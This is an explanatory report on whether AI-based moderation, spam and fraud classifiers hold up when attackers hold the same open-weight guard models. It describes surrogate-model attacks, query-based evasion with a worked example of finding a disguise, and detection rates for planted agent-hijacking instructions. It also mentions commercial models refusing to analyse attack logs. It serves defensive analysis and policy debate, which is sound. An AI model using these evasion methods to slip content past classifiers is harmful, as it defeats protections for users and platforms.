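# Can classifiers for moderation, spam and fraud hold up when attackers have the same open models?

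## How classifiers filter messages, and what an attacker can copy

A message classifier is a program that scores each message and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Mail providers use classifiers to catch spam, banks use them to catch scams, and social platforms use them to catch posts that break their rules. The operator may block a flagged message, move it to a junk folder or queue it for a human moderator.

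For a long time the typical spam filter was a small statistical program that its operator trained on its own mail and kept private. Operators now increasingly use language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, because these can pick up what a message means even when the telltale words are missing. Many of the models are open-weight, which means that anyone, including spammers and fraudsters, can download the trained parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and run or alter the model. Researchers have done a good deal of work on whether a classifier holds up when the attacker has the same model or a closely related one, but their results are easy to misread without knowing what the attacker had and what the researchers counted.

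### From language model to classifier

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An operator can use it as a classifier by giving it a policy and a message, asking for a one-word verdict, and reading the probability of the word that marks a violation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) established this approach at Meta. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's public Llama 2 model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples for one task. They used three-quarters of a set of about 14,000 labeled chatbot prompts and responses. The fine-tuned model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability that the first token is "unsafe" is the score. According to *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Microsoft's catalog page for a later version, the operator then sets a threshold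 on the score to get a yes-or-no decision.

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a variant in which the operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The software then uses only the model's raw outputs for "yes" and "no" to compute a score. If these outputs are a and b, the score is e^a / (e^a + e^b), which is 0.5 when they are equal and 0.88 when "yes" is higher by 2.

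Operators differ in how much training they do themselves. Some do none and give a general model a written policy. Others download a guard model, a language model that its maker has already trained to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. Operators with plenty of labeled messages can instead fine-tune a small open model on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) compares classifiers trained on labeled examples with models that take the policy as part of their input. A classifier trained on examples has to infer the rule from thousands of cases, so changing the rule means retraining it. A model that reads the policy can follow a new rule as soon as somebody edits the text. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat its policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run.

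High-volume services usually combine fast classifiers with slower reasoning models. In some risk areas, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, and a slower reasoning model examines only that content. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. IBM recommends a 38-million-parameter model, about 1/200 the size of its main guard model, for detecting hate, abuse and profanity when cost or speed is a constraint. A mail provider that has to score hundreds of millions of messages would probably use a model closer to the smaller size.

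Developers design guard models mostly to check what goes into and comes out of chatbots, and the models' categories reflect that purpose. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen categories for Llama Guard, which include fraud and scams as examples of non-violent crime but leave out ordinary spam. A mail provider that wants to use such a model therefore has to write its own policy or fine-tune the model.

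### The guard models of 2026

*UniGuard* (2026) compares its new guard model with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 3, which it describes as widely used. Meta calls Llama Guard 4 its latest version, and NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* dates it to April 2025. Alibaba's models handle 119 languages and dialects (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Google's *ShieldGemma* offers text models in three sizes and a separate model for images. IBM released Granite Guardian 4.1 in April 2026 as a direct replacement for its previous guard model, and fine-tuned it from the general-purpose Granite 4.1 8B (IBM, 2026). NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) is built from a Google model.

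| Maker | Guard model | Parameters | General model underneath | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Llama 4 | April 2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | Qwen3 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 and 120 billion | gpt-oss | October 2025 |
| IBM | Granite Guardian 4.1 | 8 billion | Granite 4.1 8B | April 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | Google's Gemma 3 4B | June 2026 |
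| Mistral | Shieldstral | 3 billion | an instruction-tuned model | August 2026 |
| Google | ShieldGemma 1 | 2, 9 and 27 billion | Gemma 2 | 2024 |

All of these are open-weight. An operator could instead rent a closed model, which only its maker can run, but for moderation that doesn't seem to improve results much. OpenAI compared its open gpt-oss-safeguard models with gpt-5-thinking, its closed reasoning model at the time. The open models scored higher on a test that gave credit only when a model judged a text correctly under several policies at once, while the closed model scored slightly higher on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries. This was one company testing its own products in October 2025, and OpenAI has since released stronger closed models, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter for 2026. It does help explain why a platform would choose a model it can download, which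 its attackers can download too.

### What a threshold costs

A hypothetical platform handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 10,000 (1%) are scams and 990,000 are legitimate. Its classifier catches 95% of the scams and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate messages, which is its false-positive rate. Each day it misses 500 scams and flags 990 legitimate messages. Roughly one flag in eleven is a mistake, which most operators would probably accept.

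Suppose scammers find a disguise that cuts the catch rate to 50%. The classifier now misses 5,000 scams a day, ten times as many as before. It still flags 990 legitimate messages, and the total number of flags drops from 10,490 to 5,990. Someone who watches only the flags could mistake this for a drop in scams.

Lowering the threshold would catch some disguised scams again, since they still get a score, only a lower one. But it would also flag legitimate messages that score in the same range, such as a bank's real fraud warning, a landlord's request for a deposit, or a shop's reminder about an unpaid invoice. If the platform has to accept a false-positive rate of 1% to get its catch rate back to 95%, it recovers 4,500 scams a day and flags 8,910 more legitimate messages, about two for every scam recovered. If the scores overlap more and it has to accept a 5% rate, it flags 49,500 legitimate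 messages a day, and five flags in six are wrong. The 1% and 5% rates are invented, but the imbalance between scams and legitimate messages is real. With 99 legitimate messages for every scam, one extra percentage point of catch rate catches 100 more scams, while one extra point of false-positive rate flags 9,900 more legitimate messages.

Guard models, used as released, can have false-positive rates well above 0.1%. NVIDIA ran its model on three collections of material that it assumed to be entirely harmless and got false-positive rates of 0.1%, 3% and 6%. At those rates, the imagined platform would wrongly flag between 990 and 59,400 legitimate messages a day. The collections hold questions about pictures, documents and diagrams, not mail, so a mail provider would need to measure the rate on its own traffic. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on safety checks for AI agents,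 reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of one set of violations with 9% false alarms. On instructions planted to hijack an agent, a kind of violation outside its training categories, it flagged 54% with 10% false alarms.

The right threshold depends on the platform's rules. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives results for both modes as F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are right. On one public set of prompts, the largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, labeled under a different policy, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A platform that tightens its classifier in response to an attack may move it away from the setting that suits its rules.

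### Practice copies and writing tools

An attacker can use an open model in two largely unrelated ways. The first is to practice on it as a surrogate model, a model the attacker controls that stands in for the defender's classifier. The attacker tries disguises on the surrogate until one passes, then sends that one to the real target. The attacker hopes for transfer, which means that a disguise found on one model also works against another.

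Attackers can also use an open model to write scams. A closed chatbot will often refuse to write one, and its operator can close the account of somebody who keeps asking. An open model runs on the attacker's own machine, and the attacker can pick or train one that does not refuse. Makers of guard models have also needed models that will write harmful text, because they need harmful examples for training. Alibaba's team reports that models with safety training rarely write unsafe text, so it used base models, which have not had that training. NVIDIA used an internal model that it had trained to give unsafe responses.

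Withholding guard models from release would deprive attackers of some copies to practice against, but it would not reduce the supply of writing tools. Guard models are built to give verdicts, so they are of little use for writing messages, and a writing tool does not have to resemble the classifier.

Practicing on a copy of a classifier helps an attacker more the closer the copy is to the one the platform runs. The match is closest when the platform runs a downloaded guard model unchanged and the attacker downloads the same weights. Even then, the attacker doesn't have the platform's threshold. With models such as Shieldstral or gpt-oss-safeguard, the score also depends on a policy that the platform writes, which the attacker doesn't have either. A platform that keeps the default policy loses most of this protection.

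The attacker's model matches the platform's less closely when the platform fine-tunes a public model on its own labeled messages and keeps the result secret. The attacker can download the base model but not the fine-tuned one, though the two can be very similar. NVIDIA made its guard model from Gemma 3 4B with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed, trains a small set of additional ones and then merges the two sets. NVIDIA published the resulting model, but a bank that did the same with its fraud reports presumably would not.

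An open model from another maker, built on a different base model, is the least similar to the defender's classifier. An attacker who uses one is betting that models trained on much the same internet text make some of the same mistakes.

Fewer guard models are unrelated than the number of product names suggests. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists an NVIDIA guard model built on Llama 3.1, as are some of Meta's own, and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which shares its Qwen3 base with Qwen3Guard. Use may be even more concentrated. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, counted downloads from the main public repository in February 2025 and found that Meta's Llama Guard models made up 87% of guard model downloads. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one download can serve a student project or a whole company, and private fine-tunes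 aren't counted. Still, an attacker who has to guess which model a platform runs has few likely candidates to try.

### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

An attacker with white-box access holds the classifier's weights and can compute how each change to a message moves its score. The attacker does this on their own hardware, where the defender cannot watch, and only computing costs limit the number of tries. An attacker with query access can only submit messages and see the verdict, or sometimes the score. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on chatbots and defenses, calls access black-box when the attacker sees only outputs and gray-box when the attacker also sees limited signals such as probabilities. A score lets the attacker tell which of two failed attempts came closer to passing, which a verdict alone does not reveal. But every query passes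 through the defender's system, so the defender can count queries, slow them down or ban the account.

Real cases often mix these kinds of access. An attacker with a surrogate has white-box access to the surrogate and perhaps a few hundred queries to the target. Calling this a white-box attack on the target would be misleading, and what a result means depends on which of the two models the researchers tested.

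Tests also differ in whether the attacker gets to respond. A static test uses a set of disguised messages prepared beforehand. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), for example, presented 1,445 prompts once each to ten public guard models. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, and every model faces the same material. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the disguise in response to the particular classifier. A bad result in a static test reveals a problem, but a good result shows only that the classifier can handle those messages, and a spammer whose message is blocked will normally try another.

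The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the classifier. A classifier that flags every message brings this rate down to zero, so the figure means little without the false-positive rate. The number of tries also matters. If each disguise has a 10% chance of passing and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes ten tries has about a 65% chance of getting at least one message through. Researchers could therefore report either 10% or 65% for the same attacker and classifier. The rate also includes messages that would have passed without a disguise. In the example above, the disguise accounts for 4,500 of the 5,000 missed scams.

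A disguised message must also keep its meaning. A scam does damage only if a person can read and believe it, and a threat only if its target recognizes it as one. If 60 of 100 disguised scams pass the classifier but 20 of those are too garbled to follow, the success rate should be counted as 40%. This problem is common with automatic rewording. Bassani and Sanchez wrote some of their test messages by hand because earlier automatic methods often changed the meaning. Garbled requests can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Hong and colleagues found that low success rates against chatbots sometimes reflected a model's failure to carry out the altered request rather than strong safeguards. They also found that the measured rate depends on the judge, which in most large experiments is another language model.

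## The claim that releasing models helps defenders more

Meta makes the most downloaded guard models and has argued publicly that releasing models makes people safer. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the argument in a July 2024 letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published alongside a new generation of Meta's Llama models. He used "open source" to mean roughly what this report calls open-weight, since anyone could download the weights but Meta's license restricted their use.

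In the letter, which Time quoted at length, Zuckerberg made two arguments about safety. On accidental harm, he wrote that outsiders can inspect an open system and improve it, and that open-source software has historically been more secure for this reason. On deliberate misuse, he argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check.

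Spam filtering is a favorable case for this claim. A large mail provider has far more hardware than almost any spammer, and it sees all its users' mail, so it can notice when ten thousand of them receive nearly the same message. If both download the same model, the provider can run it on every message and retrain it on every complaint, while the spammer gets a tool for writing and testing messages. The strongest form of the claim is that attackers gain from release but defenders gain more, because they have more hardware to run the model on and more people looking for its flaws.

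Critics replied in the same article. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, said that an attacker needs to get lucky only once and a defender every time. He was talking about catastrophes, and the objection is weaker for mail, where one scam in one inbox doesn't defeat a filter. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said that AI-powered attacks endanger countries with young institutions and few resources much more than they endanger Silicon Valley. His point carries over better, because a regional bank or a volunteer-run forum is in a similar position to those countries and may well have less computing power than its attackers.

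### Meta's position in 2026

Meta has gone back and forth on release since the letter. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced (Fortune, 2025). On August 10, 2026, he promised in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that it would "resume releasing some open source models". According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), the company was releasing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would follow it with a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2.

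*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the larger release, on October 15, of a model with 816 billion parameters. Meta gave it additional safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations". The license has limited commercial terms. Meta's board now approves the safety criteria for releases and reviews whether each model meets them. So Meta still favors release, but only for models that meet its own criteria.

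In the August essay, Zuckerberg repeats the argument that defenders will have more computing power to run the same models, and adds that in some cases they will also have more advanced models. The addition fits badly with the argument for releasing models, because defenders can have a better model that attackers can't get only if someone has withheld it.

### The analogy with open-source software

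The argument that revealing flaws helps defenders is older than language models. In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire asked when publishing information about a defense makes it stronger. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) summarizes him as saying that public knowledge of software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers fix them once people know about them. The opposite is true for an army, which doesn't publish a map of its minefields because outsiders could teach it little about them and the enemy could use the map to walk through.

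A spam filter is like software in that anyone can probe it by sending messages and seeing what happens. But a spammer who has the filter's weights also has something like the map. Which comparison fits better depends largely on whether the operator can fix a flaw once it becomes known.

Publishing flaws in ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates spread it. They say publication helps defenders in any field only if defenders don't already have the knowledge and can use it, and if a good fix exists and is affordable to spread. Attackers gain little if they would have found the same thing on their own or can't apply it. The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not to have discovered it.

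Several of these conditions can fail. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. In a later case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which no patch can change. Most scams also rely on ordinary behavior that nobody can fix, such as paying invoices and answering relatives who ask for help, which is partly why filters exist.

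Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss detectors, citing Grover, a 2019 model that could both write fake news articles and detect them. When its makers used the detector to screen Grover's own articles, those that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector then trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making a detection system freely available. They add that large platforms employ many AI researchers and are the most likely to make a relevant discovery themselves, so they would learn less from publication than others would. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

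Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, applied the same reasoning to model weights. They accept that openness has mostly favored defense in software, but expect the balance to lean toward attackers as models become more capable. Researchers have a poor understanding of how large models work internally, so they may not find the source of a failure, and their fixes are often only partial. Downstream users frequently don't install updates, and some have a reason not to, since a safety update typically removes something the model could do before. A developer who regrets a release can't recall the copies. Seger and colleagues were mainly worried about weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and they too called their conclusion tentative.

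The point about slow updates applies less to a filter than to a chatbot. A mail provider runs its classifier on its own servers and can replace it for every user at once. It also wants the stricter version, unlike someone who downloaded an image generator to make pictures that the update would block. Slow updates are still a problem for small operators who install a guard model and then forget to update it.

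The lack of clean fixes matters more. A software patch usually closes one hole for good, but an operator who lowers a classifier's threshold to catch a new disguise also flags more legitimate mail, and one who retrains on examples of the disguise may still miss the next one. The retrained classifier also makes errors of its own, and if its maker publishes it, attackers can download it and start practicing again. Makers can't recall a published model, but this has a limited effect here because a spammer's old copy stays useful only as long as the new version makes similar mistakes.

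### What an open model adds

Defenders of release answer that critics compare open models with a world in which attackers have no other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, focus instead on marginal risk, the risk an open model adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. They propose estimating it in six steps: identifying the threat, describing the risk that exists without open models, describing the defenses against that risk, looking for evidence of added risk, considering how easily defenders could respond, and stating the remaining uncertainties.

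Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. One of the six showed that a language model can write spear phishing messages, which are scams tailored to a particular person, but by their assessment it left out existing defenses and gave no evidence of added risk. They point out that mail filters already look for phishing, whether a person or a model wrote it. In their own preliminary estimates, the added risk was low for automatically finding flaws in software. It was considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and plausible defenses were hard to find.

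The marginal-risk argument is strong for writing tools. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and one other new American model. Scammers therefore had plenty of capable models to write with before Meta's October release, and one more can't have changed much for them.

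However, an attacker who wants to practice against a particular bank's filter may find those twenty models poor substitutes for the guard model it was built on. The phishing example is also based on the assumption that the filter works equally well before and after the release. If having the weights helps a spammer get past it, the defense is weaker after the release, and an analyst who assumed otherwise would underestimate the added risk.

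Shevlane and Dafoe had already objected to part of this reasoning. Researchers sometimes argue that a publication carries little risk because another group will soon publish the same research. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set that argument aside and ask which decision they want the whole field to adopt. That seems right for a norm covering all developers. But a single company deciding whether to release a single model in 2026 can't undo its competitors' releases, so it is more useful for that company to ask what difference its own release would make.

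Kapoor and colleagues also describe benefits for defenders. An operator can run an open model locally, without sending customers' messages to another company, and can adapt it to its own data. If many operators adapt their models, their systems will be less alike, and one flaw is less likely to defeat them all. That benefit depends on operators adapting what they download, and Llama Guard's dominance in the download figures gives some reason for doubt. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps provide no way to weigh benefits against risks or to deal with threats nobody has thought of yet.

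The US government reached a similar view of the evidence. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which found too little evidence on marginal risk to conclude that restrictions were warranted. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) recommended that the government watch for risks and leave the models then available unrestricted. The report left open the option of restricting some future classes of weights, so NTIA was judging the evidence as of 2024 and did not endorse the view that release favors defenders.

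### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

Commey (2026) modeled the dispute mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* In this setup, a laboratory has an AI model useful for both attack and defense, and three groups might use it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organized criminal group, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model. They might steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's outputs or use a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries use whatever is cheap and public. The defenders are scattered software maintainers and organizations, many short of money.

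A hypothetical social planner, who counts everyone's gains and losses, ranks four policies. The laboratory can keep control of the model, for instance by offering it as a hosted service. It can give selected defenders early access and release the weights later. It can release the weights immediately with default safeguards, or release them immediately with hardly any.

Sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute while the laboratory keeps control. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding one in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. At a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43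 years.

Release ends the wait for everybody. Looking t years ahead, it adds q × e^(−λt) to what a group can do, where q is the released model's usefulness to that group and λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. If q is 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 for the adversaries and 0.50 for the defenders one year ahead. In this mathematical model, release adds more to the defenders mainly on the condition that adversaries find substitutes faster and the released model is equally useful to both groups. In that case, withholding it had mostly been delaying the defenders.

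The result reverses easily. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, Commey calculates that adversaries gain 0.82 from release and defenders gain 0.22, a ratio of 3.7. Even adversaries who find substitutes four times as fast as defenders gain more from release than defenders do if the model is five times as useful to them. Opportunistic adversaries, who have almost no way of getting a substitute, gain nearly the full value of the model.

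So faster adversaries are not enough to justify release, and Commey calculates how fast they would have to be in a simplified version. Suppose that control would be the better policy if adversaries never found a substitute. Faster substitution reduces control's advantage over release, but only by a limited amount. Let θ be the original advantage divided by the largest possible reduction. If θ lies between 0 and 1, release becomes the better policy once the rate at which adversaries find substitutes exceeds ρθ/(1−θ), where ρ is the planner's discount rate.

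Commey's baseline for ρ is 0.35. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is also 0.35, so release is better if adversaries would need less than about three years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, the threshold rises to 1.4, and release is better only if they would need less than nine months on average. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunists would do too much damage or the losses would be permanent, control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries could find a substitute.

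Commey also compared all four policies across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, control in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, safeguarded release was best in 33.4% of cases and control in 32.3%. The amount of opportunistic misuse affected control's share more than the speed of adversaries did. Control was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest, while its share fell from 25.3% with the slowest adversaries to 12.9% with the fastest.

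In message filtering, how much release helps defenders depends largely on who they are. Withholding a guard model could delay a small mail host for years, but it would hardly delay a company like Google, which trains its own. Much spam presumably comes from attackers in Commey's opportunistic group, which gains the most from release and counts most heavily against it.

Commey's model also leaves out what attackers learn from the defenders' own tools, as when a spammer practices on a downloaded classifier. In the model, giving defenders a tool can only make them stronger. An actual filter might become weaker once everyone can examine it, a possibility explored in [mathematical models of evasion]. The model also treats access as all or nothing, while a surrogate can match its target closely or poorly.

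Commey doesn't claim to have measured the waiting times. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which leading open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But a gap between release dates doesn't measure how long a particular attacker or defender needs to put a model to use.

One incident does show a defender benefiting from open weights. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public repository of models. Its staff wanted AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried first refused, apparently because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work with an open model on their own machines. Moderators who handle threats and abuse could run into similar refusals.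 Zuckerberg's essay cites the Hugging Face case as an example of companies using open models to patch vulnerabilities, though by Commey's account the staff used the model to reconstruct the attack. This is a single case without a controlled comparison, and the staff used the model to investigate after the attack, when the attacker had no chance to adapt to it.

### Four predictions

Applied to message filters, the claim that release favors defenders makes four predictions that evidence can test.

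If releasing models helps defenders more than attackers, a spammer who has the same model as the mail provider, or a closely related one, should get only slightly more scams past the filter in readable form than a spammer who has to guess how the filter works. A large difference would count against the claim, especially if it persisted after the provider privately fine-tuned its copy.

The argument, borrowed from software, is that flaws found in public should get fixed. After a flaw is published, someone still has to produce a classifier that catches messages disguised to exploit it without flagging many more legitimate ones, and operators have to install the new classifier. The fix should also hold up against an attacker who knows about it and tries again.

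Defenders should gain more from adapting open models than attackers do. A bank can fine-tune a model on its fraud reports, and a scammer can train one to write messages that filters miss. Whether the bank came out ahead depends on how the two sides compare after both have adapted, which a higher catch rate on last year's scams would not show.

Zuckerberg's argument about misuse depends most on the claim that defenders' greater computing power should decide the contest. This requires that adding hardware keeps reducing the share of scams the defender misses at the same false-positive rate, and that an attacker can't cancel the gain with far fewer resources. A provider has to use some computing power on every message it receives, most of them legitimate, while a spammer can use a lot on one disguise and then send it to a million people.

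## What mathematical models of evasion predict

A mathematical model of evasion makes assumptions about what the sender and the filter's operator know and what resources each move takes, then predicts what both would do if they acted sensibly. Its predictions are only as reliable as those assumptions, which never hold exactly for real mail. But a model can separate effects that experiments tend to mix together, such as how much an attacker gains from having the weights and how much from being able to try again.

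### A sender who pays for every change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and a sender. The sender gains when a spam message gets through but loses something with every change to it, because a heavily altered message no longer sells the product. The sender therefore looks for the changes that get the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from delivery.

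Dalvi and colleagues used naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time, in their experiments. It weights each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. They assumed that each side knew everything about the other, including the filter's weights, so their spammer had the same knowledge of the filter as an attacker who downloads the defender's model today.

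One of the test collections used by Dalvi and colleagues held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 legitimate ones. When the simulated sender could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that accounts for such changes. When a message looks legitimate, it calculates which spam messages the sender could have turned into that message, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. This new filter missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. It did less well when the sender replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

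The recovery is impressive, but it depends on the sender not knowing that the filter has changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep taking turns, the contest never stabilized. In the word-adding version, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The sender's added words appeared in so much spam that the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The sender then switched to other words, and after the filter retrained on the new mail, the old words became useful again.

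### A sender who has to ask

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that spammers rarely have perfect knowledge of a filter. Their sender starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can test any other message but sees only whether the filter blocks it. They asked how many queries this sender needs to find a disguise that serves the sender almost as well as the best one possible. They called the task feasible if the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is mainly the number of features (message properties) the filter checks. Trying every combination of features would fail this test, since each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations.

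Their main results concern linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes. These give each feature xᵢ a weight wᵢ and flag a message if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ exceeds a threshold. If the features vary continuously and the cost of a change is proportional to its size, the sender can get arbitrarily close to the minimum-cost disguise with polynomially many queries. If each feature is either present or absent, as words are, and all changes cost the same, the sender can find a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum, again with polynomially many queries.

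The second result means a sender can evade the filter without reconstructing it. This is surprising because Lowd and Meek also proved that, in this setting, even determining whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no fast general method for doing it is known.

Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labeled by their recipients. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on which words the simulated sender could use, and the median disguise changed between 10 and 34 words. More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum, and none changed more than 50% above it. These figures leave out the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the sender never found a starting point. But both filters flagged 10% of legitimate mail,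 far more than a provider would tolerate, and a more lenient filter would presumably have been easier to get past. Lowd and Meek also thought that a sender who knew something about spam filters could manage with many fewer queries.

The proofs don't cover language models, whose scores are not a simple sum over words. With some classifiers, it is provably hard for a sender to find the message that best suits their purpose and still gets through. If a filter lets through only two messages, a sender who knows the less suitable one may have to search through exponentially many others to find the better one. Nobody would want to use such a filter, and the theory doesn't settle whether a useful language model is hard to evade in the same way.

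### What secrecy is worth in a small example

Suppose a linear filter flags scores of 5 or more and a scam message scores 6.5, so the sender has to remove more than 1.5 points. The sender has thought of twelve possible edits, each of which would lose some replies. The combination that gets past the filter and loses the fewest replies is a pair of edits that lower the score by 1.0 and 0.8, bringing it to 4.7, and together lose 2% of replies. Another edit removes 2.0 points by itself but loses 3%.

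A sender who has the weights and the threshold can calculate the best version and send it first. Without them, the sender has to test edits, which takes 12 messages to try each one alone and up to 66 more to try every pair. The single edits reveal the 3% solution, and the pairs reveal the better one. If each test carries a 2% chance that the operator notices and closes the account, the chance of completing all 78 tests on one account is 0.98⁷⁸, or about 21%. A sender who can open new accounts freely would lose one or two on average and still find the same message.

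So secrecy gives the operator time and up to 78 chances to catch the sender, but it doesn't remove the filter's weakness. Secrecy is more valuable when a lost account is hard to replace. A free mail account costs almost nothing to replace, while a bank account opened with stolen documents is harder to replace.

Partial knowledge of the filter shortens the search. If the filter returns scores as well as verdicts, 13 tests (the original message and each edit alone) show the exact effect of each edit, and researchers have used leaked scores to copy a commercial mail filter. If the sender has the weights but not the threshold, 12 tests are enough, because the sender can rank the combinations worth considering, out of 4,096 for twelve edits, by cost and keep halving the list. A similar open model could also help the sender choose which pairs to try first. If the right pair were among the first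 five, the risk of losing the account would be less than 10%.

### Choosing a filter that the sender will see

An operator who expects attackers to study the filter can account for this when training it. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modeled this as a game in which the operator commits to a filter, and the sender then sees it and decides how to change future mail. The operator picks the filter that will do best after the sender's response.

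Brückner and Scheffer contrasted their approach with two earlier ones. One assumes that the sender wants to do the operator as much harm as possible, which is too pessimistic about a fraudster who only wants money. In the other, both sides choose at the same time, which makes sense only if the sender knows nothing about the filter. They point out that this assumption fails if the sender can probe the filter. It also fails if the sender can download it.

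They trained filters on small samples of the oldest messages in four email collections and tested them on later mail. Their best version did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard linear method that doesn't account for an adversary, in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Against a filter designed for simultaneous choice, the corresponding counts were 16 and 14. Expecting the sender to adapt clearly helped, but it made little difference which of the two games the operator assumed. The advantage over ordinary methods also shrank as the filters got more training data. The spammers who wrote the later mail had never seen these filters, so the tests show how well the filters held up over time but are weak evidence of how they would perform against an attacker with a copy.

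Brückner and Scheffer also calculated how the sender in their model would respond. When the penalty for changes was small, the sender added about 15 words to each spam message and deleted about 18. When the penalty was 256 times as large, both numbers fell below one. The amount of evasion therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to rewrite messages, which language models have presumably made much easier since 2011. The model treats all senders as a single player, so it can't represent cases where some spammers have the weights and others don't.

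### Random filters and frequent retraining

An operator can also make the filter unpredictable. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, studied an operator who draws a classifier at random for each decision. People know the possible classifiers and their probabilities, but not which one the operator will draw. The best random mixture is never worse than the best single classifier, because always using one classifier counts as a mixture too.

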